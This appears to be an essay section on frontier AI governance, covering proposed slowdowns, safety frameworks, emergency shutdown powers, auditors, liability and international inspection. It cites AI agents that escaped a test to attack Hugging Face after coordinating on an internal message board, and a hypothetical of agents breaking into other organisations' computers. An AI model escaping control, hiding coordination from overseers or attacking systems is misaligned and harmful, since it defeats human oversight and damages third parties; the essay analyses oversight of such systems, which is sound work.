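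Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down now. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack computers, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

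In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. The argument for slowing down meets the main condition for waiting to be worthwhile, which is that people learn something in the meantime. But Amodei doesn't estimate how much they would learn, and lessons from today's models may not apply to much stronger ones. A temporary pause could also lead to a rush afterwards. A company that doubles its stock of chips every year would have twice as many after a one-year pause, and could quickly make up some of the lost progress, with less time to test each step. A lasting speed limit, such as the one Amodei proposes, avoids this problem.

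Slowing down AI could delay medical advances that would save lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that advanced AI would save 100,000 people a year through better medicine, so that a year's delay would lead to 100,000 more deaths. If a takeover would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a takeover by more than one in 80,000. If AI would save 10 million people a year, the reduction would have to exceed one in 800. Either reduction seems achievable if a slowdown works as intended. But a slowdown that held back only the careful developers might make a takeover more likely while also delaying better medicine.

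This makes coordination the main difficulty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two companies each gain 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 1. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. A penalty of more than 3 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in either case, if someone could detect the racing and impose the penalty.

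Some companies have slowed down on their own for short periods. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and OpenAI has complained that its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. Longer delays would probably need an agreement between companies, but Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for instance, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The US government has also delayed some releases. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. But a company can still use a model internally to build the next one while its release is delayed.

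Agreement between countries looks even harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper's reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

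### Are flexible plans easier to weaken?

If people can revise a plan in light of evidence, they can also revise it for convenience. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. The rewrite may well improve the framework, since OpenAI had learned a great deal that summer, but a company under commercial pressure could also describe a retreat as an improvement.

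Fixed rules have this problem too, because they can weaken without anyone changing their wording. The limit on lead stayed the same while scientists learned that it was far too high. Falling chip prices would have weakened SB 1047's cost threshold in a similar way. Companies may also find it easier to ignore an obsolete rule than to defend it.

A better answer is to make plans easier to tighten than to loosen. A developer could strengthen a safeguard immediately, but would have to publish its evidence, obtain outside approval and wait 90 days before relaxing one. The relaxed version would not apply to any model already in training. Some overly strict safeguards would then last longer than necessary. Companies might also promise less if they knew they could not easily withdraw a promise, which is a reason for the law to set a minimum instead of relying on promises.

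The limit on fine particles shows how such a procedure can slow efforts to weaken a rule. In November 2025, under a new administration, the Environmental Protection Agency asked a court to strike down the limit it had set the year before. To change the limit itself, the agency would have had to consult the public and give reasons that judges could examine. SB 53 requires much less of an AI company that changes its safety framework, since nobody has to approve the company's reasons.

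## Who would enforce such plans, and with what powers?

California lacks the power to approve changes to safety frameworks, and it lacks other powers too. Full enforcement would need someone to set standards, examine models and records, approve or reject plans, investigate incidents, order shutdowns in an emergency, hear appeals and punish violations.

### Who has these powers now?

This is how things stood in early December 2026:

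| Power | California | US federal government | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Nobody; developers write their own | Nobody; CAISI offers voluntary guidance | European Commission, by endorsing a Code of Practice | Nobody |
| Access to models and records | Attorney general, for records | CAISI, if the company agrees | Commission | AI Security Institute, if the company agrees |
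| Approving or rejecting plans | Nobody | Nobody | Commission can reject a plan, but need not approve one in advance | Nobody |
| Investigating incidents | Office of Emergency Services reviews reports; attorney general investigates violations | No special body; police and consumer regulators use general laws | Commission | No special body |
| Emergency orders | Nobody | Nobody, though the Commerce Department has used export controls | Commission, for models on the European market | Nobody, though ministers have general emergency powers |
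| Hearing appeals | State courts | Federal courts | EU courts | Courts |
| Penalties | Attorney general, through the courts | Only under general laws | Commission | Only under general laws |

The EU comes closest to having a full set of enforcement powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to comment, but it can skip this step in an emergency. An appeal does not suspend the decision unless a court orders it. However, the Commission probably could not stop an American company from training a model or using it internally, and most of the known incidents of 2026 began in training or testing.

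In the United States, only state laws and general statutes apply to AI, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. General statutes can be powerful. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But Congress wrote export controls to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a clumsy way to deal with a model that has escaped its developer.

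The UK's AI Security Institute is a well-regarded testing body, but it depends on companies' consent. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. In an extreme case, ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but the regulations would lapse after 30 days. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

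### Shut down first, or ask a judge first?

California's November report proposes filling the gap in emergency powers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect immediately and remain in force during court review, though the company could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters says the power is meant for when a company refuses to contain its own system.

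Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a very different procedure. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

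Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday, an independent evaluator discovers that a company's agents are breaking into other organisations' computers. They have entered ten so far, and the number doubles every 12 hours. The agents run on the company's own servers, so a shutdown would stop them, but the company wants to keep serving customers while its engineers look for the fault. The times below are guesses that assume officials need 6 hours to check the evidence under either design.

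| | California's report | Anthropic's draft, evaluator reports at once | Anthropic's draft, evaluator reports after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the report | 0 hours | 0 hours | 72 hours |
| Officials check the evidence | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Commerce prepares its case | – | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Judge hears both sides and decides | – | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Company carries out the shutdown | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
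| Total | 8 hours | 56 hours | 128 hours |
| Organisations affected | 16 | about 250 | about 16,000 |

The draft gives evaluators up to 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report an imminent risk, so what the last column shows would be legal. A judge on call might well decide in less than a day. California's design is fast only if somebody calls the state, since its report would give companies 48 hours to disclose most critical incidents.

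The draft's damage threshold might delay action longer than the judge would. If each break-in costs $2 million, the damage does not reach $1 billion until nearly three days after the evaluator's discovery. Commerce could ask the judge to act on a forecast, but the company's lawyers would dispute it, and there would be little evidence for it on Saturday morning. In California, officials could rely on the loss of control itself without estimating the damage.

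The alarm might instead be false, because the ten organisations had hired the company to test their security and nobody had told the evaluator. Under Anthropic's draft, the company would show the judge its contracts and the model would stay on. Under California's plan, the model might be off for three days before a court corrected the mistake, which would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue about $165 million. If a 48-hour delay in a real emergency would cost $1 billion, acting first is better on average whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 14%, and "compelling evidence" should imply a chance well above that.

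The least restrictive measure would be to stop only the agents with internet access, which bring in a tenth of the revenue. A mistake would then cost $16.5 million, and the break-even chance would fall to 1.6%. These figures leave out harm to customers such as hospitals, which may depend on the model.

Two bills in Congress fall between these designs. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could ask for a rapid hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A wrongful order that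 ran for the full 45 days would cost the company in the example about $2.5 billion, so the speed of the hearing matters more than the expiry date.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. An order would stay in force during an appeal, and the department would have to verify through an audit or inspection that the company had obeyed it. But the department could act only after an incident, and only if the incident happened outside "structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face came from a test, so the Act might not have covered it. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left it, but officials should not have to settle that question during an emergency.

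Safety advocates prefer the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft bill, which they say would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also considers the draft weaker than the Act, though he called it "pretty reasonable" and better than what other frontier companies had offered. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws.

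The best arrangement is probably an order that takes effect immediately but lapses within a few days unless a judge confirms it. Officials could act as quickly as under California's design, and a company that had done nothing wrong would not have to wait weeks to prove it.

### Private inspectors

States are relying on private bodies for most of the inspection work. California's SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. An early version of AB 1405 also set minimum standards for any audit that state law requires, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Newsom's September order gave officials until 1 May 2027 to publish application criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete the first steps on the register, so California is unlikely to have an approved verifier before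 mid-2027.

Yearly audits in Illinois will begin in January 2028. According to the National Law Review, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full results, while the public will get redacted summaries. The auditors will check whether each company followed its own framework, which is easier than judging whether the framework is any good.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check compliance each year. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The organisation's engineers can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but they have no special authority to decide how many new medicines would justify a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. An elected legislature, or a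 regulator answerable to one, should set the limit on risk and leave the organisation to measure whether a company meets it.

California's report is closer to this division of labour, because licensed verifiers would only turn the state's standards into tests, run those tests continually and send regulators their unredacted findings.

### Who pays the inspector?

An auditor whose client can dismiss it has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The pressure is strong in this industry because there are so few clients. If an auditor earns equal fees from five developers, offending one could cost it a fifth of its income.

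Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but a company could still replace an evaluator the next year if it disliked the findings. Because the draft sets no licensing standards for evaluators, Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

There is good evidence for a stronger remedy. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because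 the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

California's experts recommend licensing verifiers, revoking the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and considering whether officials should assign them to companies. Assignment is the most valuable of these ideas, though choosing verifiers at random makes little difference if only three organisations are qualified. Repeating some of the tests also matters, but the results are harder to interpret than repeated measurements of a chimney's emissions, because two competent teams can honestly reach different conclusions about the same model.

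### A desk inside the company

An annual audit would do little against an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and watch training as it happens, would have had a better chance of catching it. At OpenAI, two months passed between the first note on the agents' message board and the attack. An outsider with access to the logs and a duty to report might have noticed the board in that time.

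Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, and Newsom asked in his order whether California should require them. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, already stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, as government employees with a legal right to be there. An evaluator who depends on a contract can see only what the company allows, and has to leave when the contract ends. METR and Redwood Research, for instance, agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI had responded to the attack.

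*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give verifiers access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the report first. They would have to describe any limits on what they could see.

Inspectors who work for years alongside the people they oversee may start to think like them. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors the New York Fed stationed at large banks had been too deferential to those banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors between plants partly for this reason. Rotating evaluators among AI companies is harder, because each company will worry that an evaluator might carry its secrets to a rival.

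### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though its terms resemble those of an audit law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Without a statute, that person could only ask companies for information.

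The accord may have some indirect legal force. If a company falsely tells the public that an external auditor has approved its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could sue it for deception. But a company could keep every promise and still choose a lenient auditor. It could also withdraw from the accord as soon as the auditor found a serious problem.

### Should a single agency license AI?

The most complete alternative is an agency like the NRC or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would hold most of the powers in the table. Its main advantage is that a company could not go ahead without its approval. One proposed California ballot measure comes fairly close to this model. In the version the state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes, a commission would review companies' protection plans and issue or revoke annual certifications. It could also delay an expansion of a model's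 capabilities in limited circumstances and issue emergency orders.

The agency would have trouble finding staff. Ordinary US federal salaries stop at about $200,000, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. The cost of fixing this is modest, however. A levy of 0.1% on the revenue of five companies that each take in $20 billion a year would raise $100 million annually, enough for 200 specialists at $500,000 each, including their equipment and offices. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from leading companies. Many may have come for the work as much as the money, and an agency whose work was mostly checking forms would not attract them.

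Even a well-funded agency could suffer regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the companies it supervises. Many of its experts would have worked for those companies and might hope to return. Large companies might welcome elaborate requirements, since these would burden new competitors more. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help outsiders notice favouritism, and barring staff from taking jobs with developers soon after leaving would reduce the incentive for it.

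Others fear an agency that is too powerful. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, and four months later it forced the company to suspend its best models. Even if the suspension was justified, a company in that position will wonder whether its politics played a part. A government that can suspend models could also threaten a company whose chatbot criticised the president. The FRONTIER Act would require a written finding, an expiry date and reports to Congress for each order, which seems the right approach. Strictly limiting how long an order lasts harms safety less than setting a high threshold for issuing one, because officials can renew a justified order, whereas a high threshold could prevent them from acting in the first two days of an emergency.

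### Liability and insurance

Many economists would prefer to let people sue. If a developer has to pay for the harm its model does, it will look for cheap ways to prevent that harm, and no official needs to know what they are. Liability works reasonably well for damage that a company can afford, but badly for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and not at all for a takeover. The Illinois law does not allow injured people to sue under it, though they could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

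As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose an escaped model does $1 million in damage, and such an escape has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an unrecoverable loss worth $1 trillion. Under Weil's proposal, a court would add about $100 million in punitive damages, so that the company paid for the risk as well as the harm. This would give developers a strong incentive to prevent small escapes. However, a jury would have to accept the one in 10,000 estimate, and the company would bring its own expert to argue for a far lower one, such as one in a billion.

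Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk before anything went wrong. If a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, a fair annual premium is $100 million, before the insurer's costs. A shutdown system that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million a year, though the insurer would want to see it tested in a drill first. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of cover for each site, and an industry fund extends this to about $16 billion.

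Insurers have little experience on which to base premiums for loss of control, and few could pay out $100 billion. They would also ignore damage above the policy limit. Liability and insurance therefore work well for making companies careful about escapes like those of 2026, but for the worst cases someone must have the power to refuse permission.

### Free speech

In the United States, a rule requiring advance approval is especially vulnerable to legal challenge if it restricts speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system, holding that a censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. If judges treated the release of an AI model as speech, they might reject California's plan to make developers prove their compliance. Anthropic's draft, which requires the government to persuade a judge first, would be much more likely to survive.

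Courts have not settled whether a model is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a computer scientist's encryption code was speech, and that the government could not require him to get an export licence to publish it, but the court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. Two years later another appeals court distinguished what code expresses from what it does. An order to stop an agent from breaking into a hospital's computers would probably survive a free-speech challenge, because the break-in is clearly something the code does. A rule against publishing a model's weights would be harder to defend.

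Disclosure rules carry some legal risk too. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. AI companies could argue that their views on catastrophic risk are equally controversial. The state would have a better case if it asked for facts, such as test results and how long the last shutdown drill took.

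### Washington against the states

The main federal proposals would have Congress override some state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause does not cover emergency shutdowns, so California might keep its proposed power to order them but lose the audits and reports it would use to decide when to do so.

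Two years could also pass between the passage of the law and the first compulsory verification. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Issuing the first suitable licence might take another six months, and the largest developers would then have a year to hire a verifier.

Companies have understandable reasons for wanting one set of rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn existing and pending state laws into national ones. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have also written a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do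 more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

Under one compromise, federal law would replace each state duty only when a federal body was ready to enforce an equivalent one. Companies would have to follow several sets of rules for longer, but the American laws are already so similar that this should not cost them much.

### Inspecting another country's AI

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among US states and other countries that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. There is no such consensus about inspection, and no international body has the right to enter a data centre.

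An inspection body would first have to find the computers, which is the most feasible part of its work. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer needs about 29,000 of them running for 100 days to carry out 10^26 operations. With cooling, the chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a town of 30,000 homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size, and inspectors could compare its chips with the manufacturers' sales records. But if better software halved the computing needed every year, 3,600 chips would be enough after three years, and they would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

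Inspectors would then have to learn what the chips were doing. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and a limit on automated AI research would be even harder to check. Inspectors would also need evidence that the model's weights were secure and that a shutdown worked. A government is unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the weights of its best model, so researchers are looking for ways to prove facts about a training run without revealing its contents. No country has yet accepted such a method for a treaty.

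After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If the agents in the Friday night example had broken into a Chinese power company, American officials could use the channel to tell Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack, and to ask for help finding the affected machines.

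The public statements do not describe any duty to report an incident, any right to inspect or any limit on what either country may build. Chinese officials could not order the American company to stop its agents, and American officials could not give that order to a Chinese company. Countries can set up such channels long before they agree to anything stronger. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to inspect each other's missile bases until 1987.
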